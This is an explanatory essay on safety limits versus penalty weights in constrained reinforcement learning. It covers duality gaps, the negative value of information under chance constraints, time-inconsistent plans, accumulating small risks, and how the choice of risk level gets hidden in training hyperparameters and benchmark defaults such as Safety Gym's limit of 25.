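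Szepesvári gives a general reason. For any fixed weight, the weighted problem is an ordinary decision process and so has a deterministic solution. If solving the weighted problem were enough, no problem with a limit would need a random policy, but this one does. At the right multiplier, the policy the designer wants maximises the weighted score, but other policies have the same score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

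Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy, including always playing rock, breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. But a player who always plays rock starts to lose once the opponent adapts. In the same way, the designer needs a policy that would leave the multiplier unchanged if the algorithm adjusted it again.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) deal with the ties by adjusting the multipliers while the system operates. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. With fixed multipliers, the agent either returns to the base as often as it can or stays in one region forever, unless both multipliers equal 1, in which case all policies tie.

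Their method first trains one policy that takes any multipliers as input. During operation, the multiplier for a neglected region rises until the agent goes there. In a simulation with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps. The changing multipliers replace the coin toss with a schedule, which is easier to explain. But the agent still meets its limits only on average over time, like a drone that alternates between B and D.

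Another remedy is to break the ties. Many multiplier methods come with a guarantee only for a policy picked at random from all those produced in training, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out, and the one picked may be far over the limit. They add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, so that each multiplier has exactly one best policy. In Szepesvári's example, a bonus of size τ makes the probability of staying on the left

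p = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − λ)/τ))

With τ = 0.05, a multiplier of about 1.055 gives p = 3/4 and one of about 0.965 gives p = 1/3. Each limit with a random solution now has its own weight, but weights only 0.09 apart give very different policies. A smaller bonus makes the policy even more sensitive to the weight, and a larger one gives up more reward for randomness. Nobody could sensibly pick such a weight by hand, but Lu and colleagues' algorithm finds it from the limit.

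### A curve that bends the wrong way

Ramirez and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work, in which fixed weights fail for every limit between 0 and 1. A designer chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below the limit ε. If cos x stands for lost performance and sin x for harm, raising x reduces the loss from 1 to 0 and increases the harm from 0 to 1, so the best choice is the x at which the harm reaches the limit. With ε = 0.6, the lost performance there is 0.8.

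With a fixed weight c, the designer instead minimises cos x + c sin x. This function rises and then falls, so its minimum is always at one of the two ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, with the maximum harm. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, with no harm and no performance. If c equals 1, both ends give the same minimum value.

Using the correct multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.75, which makes the penalised loss 1 at x = 0, 0.75 at x = π/2 and 1.25 at the right answer. The slopes balance at the right answer, as they do in the convex case, but here that point is the maximum over the whole range instead of the minimum.

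A multiplier that changes during optimisation can still lead to the right answer, but plain updates either oscillate around it or get stuck at one end. When Ramirez and colleagues added a strong proportional term, as in the PID controller described earlier, the method found the right x at every limit they tested. They recommend optimising under the limit itself when a requirement is not negotiable, partly because outsiders can check a stated limit.

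The example proves that weights can fail, but not how often they fail for real neural networks. Designers can't easily tell in advance whether weights will fail, because checking the relevant part of the trade-off curve requires solving the problem with the risk limit in place.

Mixing would close the gap here too. If the designer chose x = π/2 six times in ten and x = 0 otherwise, the average harm would be 0.6 and the average lost performance would be 0.4, half the loss from the best single x. However, the harm would be at its maximum whenever the designer chose x = π/2.

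### Why decision processes have no gap

In a decision process, policies can mix actions at every step, which makes the theory much more favourable to weights. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the result in their title for expected-cost constraints. To see what it means, take the best weighted score at each multiplier, counting only the cost above or below the limit d:

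U(λ) = max over π of J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

U(λ) is never lower than the best reward available within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit has no penalty subtracted from its reward and may have a bonus added. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of U(λ) and that best reward.

For the drone with four settings and a 1% limit, U is lowest at a weight of about 6.7, where B and D tie at 63.3 deliveries. The best single setting gives 61 deliveries, which leaves a gap of 2.3. If the operator may mix settings, the best average is also 63.3, so there is no gap.

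Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for every decision process in which rewards and costs are bounded, policies may randomise freely and at least one policy meets all the limits with room to spare. Their proof uses the same discounted visit counts as linear programming. Averaging these counts for two policies gives the counts for a third policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the other two. Every point on the straight line between two policies is therefore attainable, so the frontier can't have a dent like the one at C.

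The earlier examples don't contradict this theorem. The four-setting drone has a gap because the operator can't mix settings, and the cosine example has one because the designer must choose a single x. Szepesvári's example has no gap, since with β = 0.8 the lowest value of U is 0.4, which is also what the best policy earns. The right weight gives the correct reward but doesn't identify which policy earns it.

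Paternain and colleagues concluded that using weights and using limits give the same Pareto frontier. The two approaches therefore reach the same trade-offs, but not necessarily the same policies. Two years later, in the paper with the monitoring agent, the same four researchers clarified that every optimal policy under a limit also maximises the weighted score at the right multiplier, but a policy that maximises that score may break the limit.

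For neural networks, the gap may be small but not zero. If a network can imitate any policy to within an error δ, the bound on the gap is proportional to δ/(1 − γ), so a discount factor γ of 0.99 multiplies the error by 100 in the bound. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use may not be this flexible, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread around it. Such a network can't represent a policy that is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

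In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap nearly disappeared when they solved each weighted problem exactly. It grew when they forced the policy to treat larger blocks of the map alike, and with very large blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

### What the equivalence leaves open

Weights and limits therefore describe the same frontier if the designer limits an expected cost and accepts random policies. Optimizing with fixed weights gives the corners of the frontier, and choosing randomly between the corner policies gives the points between them. Without this mixing, the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the problem is convex. In other problems, limits can lead to policies that no fixed weight would select.

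Even where the two approaches agree on the best policy, they may rank the others differently, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single reward function can rank all policies the way a limit does, except in special cases such as a limit that every policy meets. For example, at a weight of about 6.7, settings B and D have the same score, although B has half the permitted risk and D has twice the permitted risk. Ranking every policy correctly is a demanding standard, but a training algorithm that stops slightly short of the best score could easily end up with D.

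A matching limit and weight also stop matching when circumstances change. For the drone with a speed dial, a limit of 1% and a penalty of 30 deliveries per percentage point lead to the same speed. They may no longer do so if new sensors halve the risk at every speed, or if demand falls so that each speed yields half as many deliveries.

| Situation | With the 1% limit | With the penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|
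| Original drone | 60 deliveries at 1% risk | 60 deliveries at 1% risk |
| Better sensors | 85 deliveries at 1% risk | 120 deliveries at 2% risk |
| Lower demand | 30 deliveries at 1% risk | 15 deliveries at 0.25% risk |

With the penalty, an operator who gets safer sensors flies so much faster that the risk doubles. The limit prevents this. When demand falls, though, the operator with the limit keeps exposing people to the same risk for half the benefit, while the operator with the penalty cuts the risk by three quarters. Duality matches a limit to a weight on one curve, but it doesn't show which of the two the operator should keep fixed when the curve changes.

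## Do fixed limits lead to consistent decisions?

A decision-maker can follow a fixed limit and still make inconsistent choices. Since the 1970s, decision theorists, engineers and philosophers have found four kinds of example. An operator may earn more by refusing a free test, or reverse a choice because of a coin toss that should make no difference. An operator may also want to abandon a plan halfway through although nothing unforeseen has happened, or approve every step of a programme that is far too risky as a whole. Much depends on whether the limit applies to a whole plan in advance or to each decision, given what the operator knows by then, and the wording of a limit often doesn't specify which.

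### A free test that costs money

Suppose a company owns a machine that has a 4% chance of being faulty. A fast run fails if the machine is faulty, but it earns the company 100 either way, because other people suffer the harm. A slow run earns 50 and never fails. A safety rule caps the probability of failure, given what the company knows, at 5%.

Without further information, the company is allowed to run the machine fast and earns 100. Suppose an engineer offers a free test that always detects a fault. In 96% of cases the machine passes and the company still earns 100. In the other 4% the company knows of a fault, so it has to run the machine slowly and earns 50. The average is 98, so the company would pay up to 2 to avoid the test. A less accurate test that detects only half of all faults, with no false alarms, lowers the average only to 99, because the company has to run the machine slowly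 in just 2% of cases.

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, published an example in which information had a negative value under a chance constraint, and perfect information was worth even less than a sample. Blau called this "an apparent dilemma". The objection to limits assumes that free information never leaves a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. Someone who follows a limit can be worse off with free information, so on this argument following a limit can't be rational.

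Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, proved that the assumption holds when no such limit applies. In terms of earnings, the proof uses a curve showing the most the company can expect to earn at each probability of a fault. Each action gives a straight line, and the company picks the highest line at each point, so the curve is convex. A test replaces the 4% probability with a spread of probabilities, here 0% and 100%, that still averages 4%. On a convex curve, average expected earnings over this spread are never lower than expected earnings at 4%. Under the 5% rule, however, the company can earn 100 at any probability up to 5% but only 50 above it. This drop means the curve is no longer convex, so the proof fails.

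The company can remove the loss by applying the limit before the test, to the plan as a whole. The plan "run fast whatever the test shows" has a 4% chance of failure, so it meets the limit and earns 100. The company can then ignore the result, so the test is worth 0 instead of −2. But in 4% of cases the company will knowingly run a machine that is certain to fail, which few regulators would accept.

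Another way is to drop the limit and charge the company a price L for each failure. An untested fast run is then worth 100 − 0.04L. With the test, a company that pays more than 50 per failure will run a faulty machine slowly, so it expects to earn 98. The test is therefore worth

0.04L − 2

for any L above 50, until L reaches 1,250. Beyond that, an untested company would run slowly anyway and the test is worth 48. The test was always useful, since it prevents four failures in every 100 runs at a cost of 50 each. The 5% rule gives the company no credit for this, because a 4% risk already complies.

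### Does a price answer Blau?

Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, were sceptical of Blau's dilemma. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), they described results that Blau "believes lead to a dilemma" and complained that he only hinted at his wider contrast between Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics.

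Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, used a utility function to calculate the value of a sample, and the anomalies disappeared. LaValle objected in a *Response* (1987) that the utility-function problem was not equivalent to the chance-constrained one, so the absence of anomalies couldn't refute Blau's example. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau then re-examined the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information under chance constraints.

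LaValle's objection seems right, and the machine example shows why. Like the company with the limit, a company that counts each failure as a loss of 1,000 would run the machine fast at any fault probability up to 5% and slowly above it. But it would value the perfect test at 38, while the company with the limit values it at −2, so only the company without the limit would want the test.

### Owners who would rather not know

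This difference explains much real-world behaviour. Pozzi and his co-authors treat a limit as something society imposes on an owner who doesn't bear the full loss from a failure. If society counts a failure as a loss of 1,000 and the owner counts it as zero, a 5% limit makes the owner choose as society would want at every probability of failure, but it doesn't make the owner want the same information as society.

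In the main example, a failure costs the owner three times as much as a repair, so the owner would repair only if the probability of failure exceeded one third. Society puts the cost of a failure at ten repairs, so it requires a repair when the probability exceeds 10%. An owner whose estimate is just below 10% would pay up to 14% of the cost of a repair to avoid a moderately accurate inspection, and might pay up to 35% to avoid one that reveals almost nothing. The second figure is so high because even a nearly useless inspection can have a 50% chance of pushing the estimate above the threshold, which would cost the owner 70% of the price of a repair.

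The opposite happens just above the threshold, where the owner would pay up to 56% of the repair cost for the same moderately accurate inspection. In the machine example, suppose the chance of a fault is 5.1% and a weak test will move it to either 4.9% or 5.3%, with equal probability. The test provides almost no information about the machine, but it is worth 25 because it gives the company an even chance of being allowed to run the machine fast. If the company instead put a price of 1,000 on each failure, the same test would be worth 0.5.

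Pozzi and colleagues mention an environmental clean-up in which the people in charge took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. The law can add to this incentive, because courts usually punish recklessness, which involves knowing about a risk, more severely than negligence. AI developers who promise safeguards above a certain level of measured risk may be similarly tempted to limit testing. The temptation depends on the regulator learning the result, and *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) assumes that the owner has to share it. The paper extends the analysis to maintenance over many years and discusses how the same distortions can arise with a single inspection or continuous monitoring.

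Pozzi and colleagues propose to fix this by changing what the owner pays. Society could charge the owner an extra seven times the cost of a repair for each failure, or subsidise 70% of every repair. It could also combine a penalty of about four times the cost of a repair with a 30% subsidy, which would pay for itself under their assumptions. The owner would then choose to repair above 10% without any rule, so the limit would be redundant. A regulator who can't set such prices, perhaps because the owner would go bankrupt after a failure, can make inspections compulsory instead. Blau's example therefore gives regulators a strong reason not to let companies decide whether to test, but it is a weaker argument against having a limit at all.

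### A coin toss that reverses a choice

Fixed limits conflict with independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Independence says that if someone prefers one option to another, they should still prefer it when a coin toss may replace both with the same third option. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the usual justification, which is that the choice makes no difference if the coin lands heads and both options are replaced, and if it lands tails, the person faces the original choice.

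In the example of the drone with four settings, an operator with a 1% risk limit prefers B, with 60 deliveries and a 0.5% risk, to D, with 70 deliveries and a 2% risk. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the drone flies, and the operator has to choose the setting before the toss. D then averages 35 deliveries at a 1% risk, and B averages 30 at 0.25%. Both meet the limit, so the operator now prefers D. The preference changes even though the setting matters only on days when the drone flies, and on those days each setting has the same deliveries and risk as before.

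Limits also conflict with continuity, the axiom that some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as one in between. A setting with 65 deliveries at a risk of exactly 1% would just meet the limit, and the operator would prefer it to B, and B to D. Mixing in even a tiny chance of D would break the limit and make the mixture worse than B, so no mixture of the new setting and D is exactly as good as B.

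*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single reward, added up over time, can represent a set of goals if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Two of these are independence and continuity. The preferences must also be able to compare any two options and must not be circular. The fifth axiom requires that placing the same event before two options changes the strength of the preference between them only by a discount factor. The paper also uses a small example of a constrained decision process to show that a limit can break independence and continuity.

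A defender of limits could apply the limit after the toss. D then breaks the limit every day the drone flies, so the operator chooses B in both cases. But a limit that applies after the toss also applies after a test, and the operator again has a reason to avoid information.

The other reply is that rationality does not require independence here. For a resident who cares about the total risk over a year, the operator is right to fly faster when there are fewer flights. As with alternating between B and D, this is less convincing to someone who is under the drone only on a day when it flies at D.

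### Plans that look wrong halfway through

In an ordinary decision process, the best plan remains the best from every state it can lead to. This property, called Bellman's principle, lets a planner work backwards from the end and gives an operator who stops to reconsider no reason to change the plan. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail when a plan must keep an average within a limit.

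In Haviv's example, a process has a 50% chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, a controller chooses between a cautious option that earns $10 a step and a risky one that earns $20 a step but spends 10% of the time in bad states. The limit on time in bad states is 12.5%. At the start, the best permitted plan is the cautious option, because planning to take the risky one would bring the average time in bad states to 15%. But a controller who reaches the choice and applies the same limit afresh would take the risky option, because its 10% is within the limit.

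Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the limit has changed. The unlucky half of cases already uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. That leaves 2.5 points for the other half, so in that half, bad states are allowed 5% of the time. Under this new limit, the cautious option is still best and a form of Bellman's principle holds.

The arithmetic is correct, but it requires the controller to hold back because of bad luck that didn't happen. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that this concern is legitimate and give an example in which the remaining allowance is absurdly generous. Someone with a small chance of winning the lottery wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average. If they win, the best plan is to squander all the money, because a win is so unlikely that being broke afterwards hardly changes the average.

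Haviv's remedy was to require every possible run to meet the limit. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but it makes Haviv's example impossible to solve, since half of all runs spend 20% of the time in bad states whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the decision-maker can control. The controller may then take the risky option, which restores consistency. But the average time in bad states rises to 15%, so people who expected at most 12.5% would have reason to complain.

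*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a more alarming example. A robotic rover can drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward, but there is a 50% chance that it is rocky and will do 10 units of damage to the rover's wheels. The limit on expected damage is 5. The rover first gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. If the reading is "rocky", the expected damage in tunnel A is 8, and otherwise it is 2. The average is exactly 5, so the best plan under the limit is to take tunnel A even after a reading of "rocky", although the smooth tunnel B is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

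Replanning doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified version of the example, the original plan earns 12 on average, and a plan that avoids tunnel A from the start earns 10. A rover that starts on the original plan and switches to tunnel B after a bad reading earns less than 10, so it would have done better with the second plan.

Ho and colleagues' solution requires the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost to stay within the limit after every possible observation. They proved that Bellman's principle then holds and that the rover never needs to choose at random. In their experiments, the rewards remained competitive with the ordinary method's, but in the simplified example the best reward falls from 12 to 10. Without a sensor, the rover could still take tunnel A at an expected cost of exactly 5, so under the new rule the sensor lowers its reward, as in Blau's dilemma.

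Enforcing a safety limit at every step can eliminate all of the reward. In an example from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), a controller needs a safety score of at least ½. A risky first move leads with equal probability to a good state, where the safety score and reward are both 1, or a bad state, where both are 0. A safe first move guarantees a safety score of 1 but no reward. The risky move meets the limit if safety is averaged over the whole plan, because its expected safety score is ½, and its expected reward is also ½. If the limit applies separately in every state, the bad state violates it, so the controller has to choose the safe move and gets no reward.

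Other work accepts inconsistency. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) distinguishes a precommitment policy, which is best from the planner's point of view, from an equilibrium policy, which takes account of how the decision will look at later stages. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) proves that, for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, there is a way of measuring risk at each later stage that makes the policy consistent. This partly answers Haviv, because a sensible plan can always be made to look right halfway through. But the measure is tailored to the plan, so the proof gives an operator no independent reason to trust the plan. An operator could probably justify sending the rover into the rocky tunnel in this way.

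### A hundred small risks

Suppose a rocket company is allowed to launch whenever the chance of failure is at most 1%. It makes 100 launches, each with a risk of exactly 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Each launch is within the limit, but few people who consider 1% the highest acceptable risk would approve the whole programme.

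Philosophers discuss this problem when they consider absolute moral rules, such as a ban on killing the innocent whatever the benefit. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what such a rule requires of someone who isn't sure whether it applies. In one case, a skier will kill several people unless somebody shoots the skier, and nobody can be certain whether the threat is deliberate. A rule might permit the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold. With two such skiers in different places, the rule could permit each shot on its own but forbid taking both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent could be above the threshold.

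Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the argument in full. An absolutist could forbid any action with the slightest chance of breaking the rule, but that would forbid almost everything. Forbidding only actions that are certain to break it would have little effect, because hardly anything is certain. A probability threshold between these extremes conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is acceptable to do A whether or not one does B, and to do B whether or not one does A, it should be acceptable to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either wire would defuse it but cutting both would set it off, because cutting one is acceptable only if the other stays intact.

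The natural reply is that the launches can't be judged separately, because the limit covers the whole sequence. Each launch would then need a much stricter limit, about 0.05% for an overall risk of 5%. Huemer objects that a limit on the whole sequence would have the absurd result of forbidding criminal trials, since over millions of trials even a very cautious court system will almost certainly convict someone innocent. It is also unclear whose risks count. If every jury's do, the standard of proof has to rise with each trial, but if only a juror's own do, people who have served before need stronger evidence than newcomers.

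This is a serious problem for a moral absolutist, who needs the threshold to mark a real moral boundary, but a regulator can decide that a limit covers one company's launches in one year. That choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a company may try to evade the limit by splitting in two, but people can accept this, as they do with tax years.

A different reply is to limit the risk to each person, as the British limits on industrial risk do. A hundred launches over a hundred different towns might then be acceptable, because no resident faces more than one of them. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier trying to end a war under a rule that no innocent person may face more than a 10% risk of death. The rule forbids him to end it by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but allows him to end it by picking one of ten cities at random and destroying it, along with its million innocent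 inhabitants. A limit on individual risk therefore needs another rule that accounts for the total number of victims. In the British framework, that rule is the duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Huemer's solution is to give each serious wrong a large but finite weight and multiply it by its probability, so that the risk can be traded off against benefits. Others think absolutists can keep their position. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that orthodox expected utility theory can itself answer the critics.

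### Choosing from the frontier

An operator can avoid all four problems by using the trade-off curve to decide how much performance one failure offsets, and then keeping to that rate. Tests never have a negative value, coin tosses don't reverse choices, and the best plan stays the best. If each of 100 launches is worth its risk at that rate, so is the whole programme, provided that two failures are twice as bad as one. The programme still has a 63% chance of at least one failure, which the operator has knowingly accepted.

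People who choose a point by eye have no such guarantee. Without the free test, the company can earn 100 with a 4% risk or 50 with none. The test improves this frontier by adding a plan that earns 98 with no risk. But a manager might think that 4% looks small and choose 100 anyway. If the test then reveals a fault, the plan is to run the machine fast for an extra 50, knowing that it will fail. A manager who refuses has abandoned the plan, much as the replanning rover did. The two choices are inconsistent, because turning down the 98 implies a price of less than 50 per failure, while refusing to run the faulty machine fast implies a price of more than 50.

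Small risks can also build up unnoticed. A manager who looks at a separate curve for each launch may accept a 1% risk a hundred times without seeing that the combined risk is 63%. Keeping safety and performance as separate scores doesn't help either. Bowling and colleagues note that rewards with several dimensions can express more goals than a single reward, but only by violating at least one of the axioms. For example, someone who can't compare B with D before seeing the curve doesn't have complete preferences. The consistency objections therefore favour a fixed weight on safety over a limit, but they favour a frontier over a limit only if the person choosing from it applies the same weight every time.

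### Limits as promises and as rights

Limits usually come from institutions that don't fully trust somebody, such as a regulator that doubts a company or a company that doubts its own future judgement. The objections depend instead on treating a limit as an expression of one rational agent's aims. Koessler and colleagues defended risk thresholds for AI as a guard against motivated reasoning. On this view, the limit exists to overrule a later wish to change the plan, so such a wish is no argument against it.

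This defence works better against a controller who wants to take more risk than against one who wants to take less. The rover outside a probably rocky tunnel has new evidence of danger, so holding it to the old plan would be foolish. An institution can let operators become more cautious at any time but require someone else's consent before they take more risk. This rule gives up some performance. It also gives operators a reason to avoid bad news, so it needs to come with compulsory tests.

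A limit can also express a right. Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* offers an alternative to theories that make moral restrictions depend on probabilities, but a regulator who has to approve a machine can hardly avoid naming a probability. If people near the machine have a right not to face more than a 5% risk, the company's loss of 2 from the free test is no objection to the rule, because the company has lost only the chance to expose them to a danger it preferred not to know about.

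The rights defence also explains why the cost of preventing a failure can differ from place to place under a fixed limit. Suppose one machine has a 4% chance of a fault and earns an extra 50 when it runs fast, while another has a 6% chance and earns an extra 500. Under the 5% rule, only the second machine has to slow down, at a cost of about 8,300 for each failure prevented. Slowing the first would cost 1,250 per failure. Anyone who wants to prevent as many failures as possible should prefer to spend the 500 on slowing ten machines of the first kind, which would prevent 0.4 failures on average instead of 0.06. The people who live beside the second machine can reply that they are owed the same protection as everyone else, however much its owner earns.

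## How the choice of risk gets hidden in training settings

People can dispute a level of risk only if somebody has stated it. Ramirez and colleagues use this point to argue against fixed penalty weights, which they also showed can miss the best policy under a limit. When a developer trains a system with a penalty weight, the problem doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. The system's level of harm is a by-product of the weight, and a developer who lowers the weight relaxes the safety requirement without announcing it.

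A penalty weight is a hyperparameter, a training setting that the developer chooses and the system doesn't learn from data. Developers adjust hyperparameters constantly, usually to improve performance, so nobody is likely to question one more change. If a programmer halves the crash penalty for the drone with four settings and its risk quadruples, the project's records may show only one altered number in a long file.

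Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that must treat different groups equally. A developer can accept a small gap between the groups in exchange for higher accuracy, then report only the accuracy. Anyone with access to the classifier can still measure the gap but has no stated limit to compare it with.

### Twenty weights and twenty step sizes

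Ramirez and colleagues also tested how hard it is to reach a stated level by choosing a weight. They trained a two-class classifier that was required to give class "0" an average predicted probability of at least 70%. This requirement is unrelated to safety but easy to measure. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, which is adjusted automatically during training.

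None of the fixed weights brought the average to the 70% target. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, and the other five were so small that the multiplier didn't grow enough before training ended. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, but 74% accurate with the closest fixed weight that met the condition, which overshot the target.

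The comparison is slightly unfair to fixed weights. All the missing values lie between a weight of 1 and the next weight tried, 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a weight that works. Their point is that the same coarse search found 15 good step sizes and no good weight. In another test, which repeated earlier work, finding a weight that removed about half of a neural network's parameters took seven training runs. A method that works directly with the limit can do this in one run, and in their timings a run with a multiplier took only 2% to 5% longer.

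The search also matters for accountability. A developer who tunes a weight sees another combination of performance and harm with each trial run, and decides when to stop. The developer has therefore seen part of the trade-off curve and picked a point on it, while everyone else sees only the final weight.

Ramirez and colleagues discuss several arguments for using penalties instead of fixed limits. A penalty may suit the problem better when there is no clear threshold. Penalties are also simple and often work well enough, while training with a limit can oscillate or fail. And a system that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. They reply that the last problem affects penalties just as much, and that convenience is a poor reason to soften a non-negotiable requirement.

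That reply works for a legal maximum, but in many safety decisions people disagree about whether the requirement is negotiable, and the choice of training method can't settle that. The accountability argument also supports publication more than limits. Developers who use a weight can still publish the level of harm that results, and a limit can go unread in the training settings just as a weight can.

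### The same limit on different tasks

Even a published limit can be hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the shape of the trade-off curve around it. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) maps these curves for eight tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite of simulated robot tasks similar to Safety Gym. In four tasks a robot moves around while avoiding certain objects or areas, and in the other four it has to run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

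For each task, they trained robots with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. They then compared three ways of meeting a limit: the fixed weight that, judging by the curve, should meet it, a plain multiplier, and a multiplier with the PID rule. They tested each method on two limits per task. The whole experiment took 2,480 training runs.

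The table gives the average reward for three of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets. Bold type marks the highest reward among the methods that met the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed weight | Plain multiplier | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | **43.4** (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | **46.1** (23.4) |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | **6.6** (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
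| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | **0.5** (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | **5.4** (24.9) |

With the plain multiplier, raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than triples the reward on Goal and adds nothing on Circle. A developer who sets a limit of 10 on both tasks therefore gives up most of the performance on Goal and very little on Circle.

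The slope of each curve is the reward gained per unit of added harm, and a limit alone doesn't show it. On Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that, so raising the limit beyond 20 gains little reward. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, where a robot has to move forward quickly under a speed limit, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

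The best method also changed with the limit. The same method earned the most reward within both limits in only one of the eight tasks. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the changing slope of the curve. A method that stays well below the limit gives up a lot of reward where the curve is steep but little where it is flat, so on steep stretches the winner tends to be a method that lands just under the limit. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since results varied widely between runs. Still, a researcher who tests at a single limit may be deciding which algorithm wins without meaning to.

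On Goal, no method kept the average cost within the limit of 25. Two missed by only about 0.5, which hardly matters in practice, but the PID rule missed by almost 6. Its cost was 27.5 under a limit of 10 and 30.8 under a limit of 25, so the limit made little difference to how safely the robot behaved. This is probably because Spoor and colleagues used very small gains of 0.0001, so an excess cost of 20 raises the penalty by only about 0.002 per update. The penalty may still have been rising when training ended. The robot's behaviour seems to have depended more on the gains than on the limit, and anyone who read only the stated limit of 10 would have badly misjudged it.

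### Where the number 25 comes from

Many experiments in safe reinforcement learning use a limit of 25, which goes back to Safety Gym. OpenAI's release notice, *Safety Gym* (2019), presented the software as a standard way to compare algorithms. Ray and colleagues argued that limits are the natural way to state safety requirements. The software left the limit to the human designer, but they needed one for their own experiments, so they used 25 for all 18 arenas with hazards and gave no reason. The number appears in a paragraph on hyperparameters, between the size of the neural networks and the amount of data per update.

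Later software adopted the number. The example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, which documents a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, sets the limit at 25, the starting multiplier at 0.001 and the multiplier's learning rate at 0.035. The documentation of another library, FSRL, gives a default limit of 10 for one algorithm. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, which documents a third library, lists the limit as one of four settings for the multiplier and describes it as the "tolerance of constraint violation". That description is misleading, because a robot with a cost of 20 under a limit of 25 hasn't violated the constraint.

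A shared default makes it easier for researchers to compare algorithms, but 25 is not a particularly informative limit even for that purpose. Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two limits per task, one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter, and 25 isn't among them for any of the eight tasks. For example, they suggest 15 and 40 for Goal, and 50 and 150 for Button.

Imposing one number on every task can make some limits too loose and others too strict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* imposed a limit of 20 on every task in one experiment, which raised the limit on three running tasks from 5. A robot trained with the true costs then broke the speed limit about four times as often but earned only 1% to 7% more reward. On Push, where a robot moves a box past obstacles, the limit fell from 35 to 20 and the reward fell by 62%. The number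 20 alone gives a developer no reason to treat these tasks differently, but a developer who saw the results would probably keep the stricter limit for running and think hard about the one for pushing.

In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set the cost limit to zero instead of the usual 25 on box-pushing tasks. The Lagrangian methods then failed to earn a reasonable reward, which they attributed to unstable training. A limit of zero is especially awkward for a plain Lagrange multiplier, which falls only when the cost is below the limit. A count of unsafe steps can't fall below zero, so every unsafe step raises the penalty permanently.

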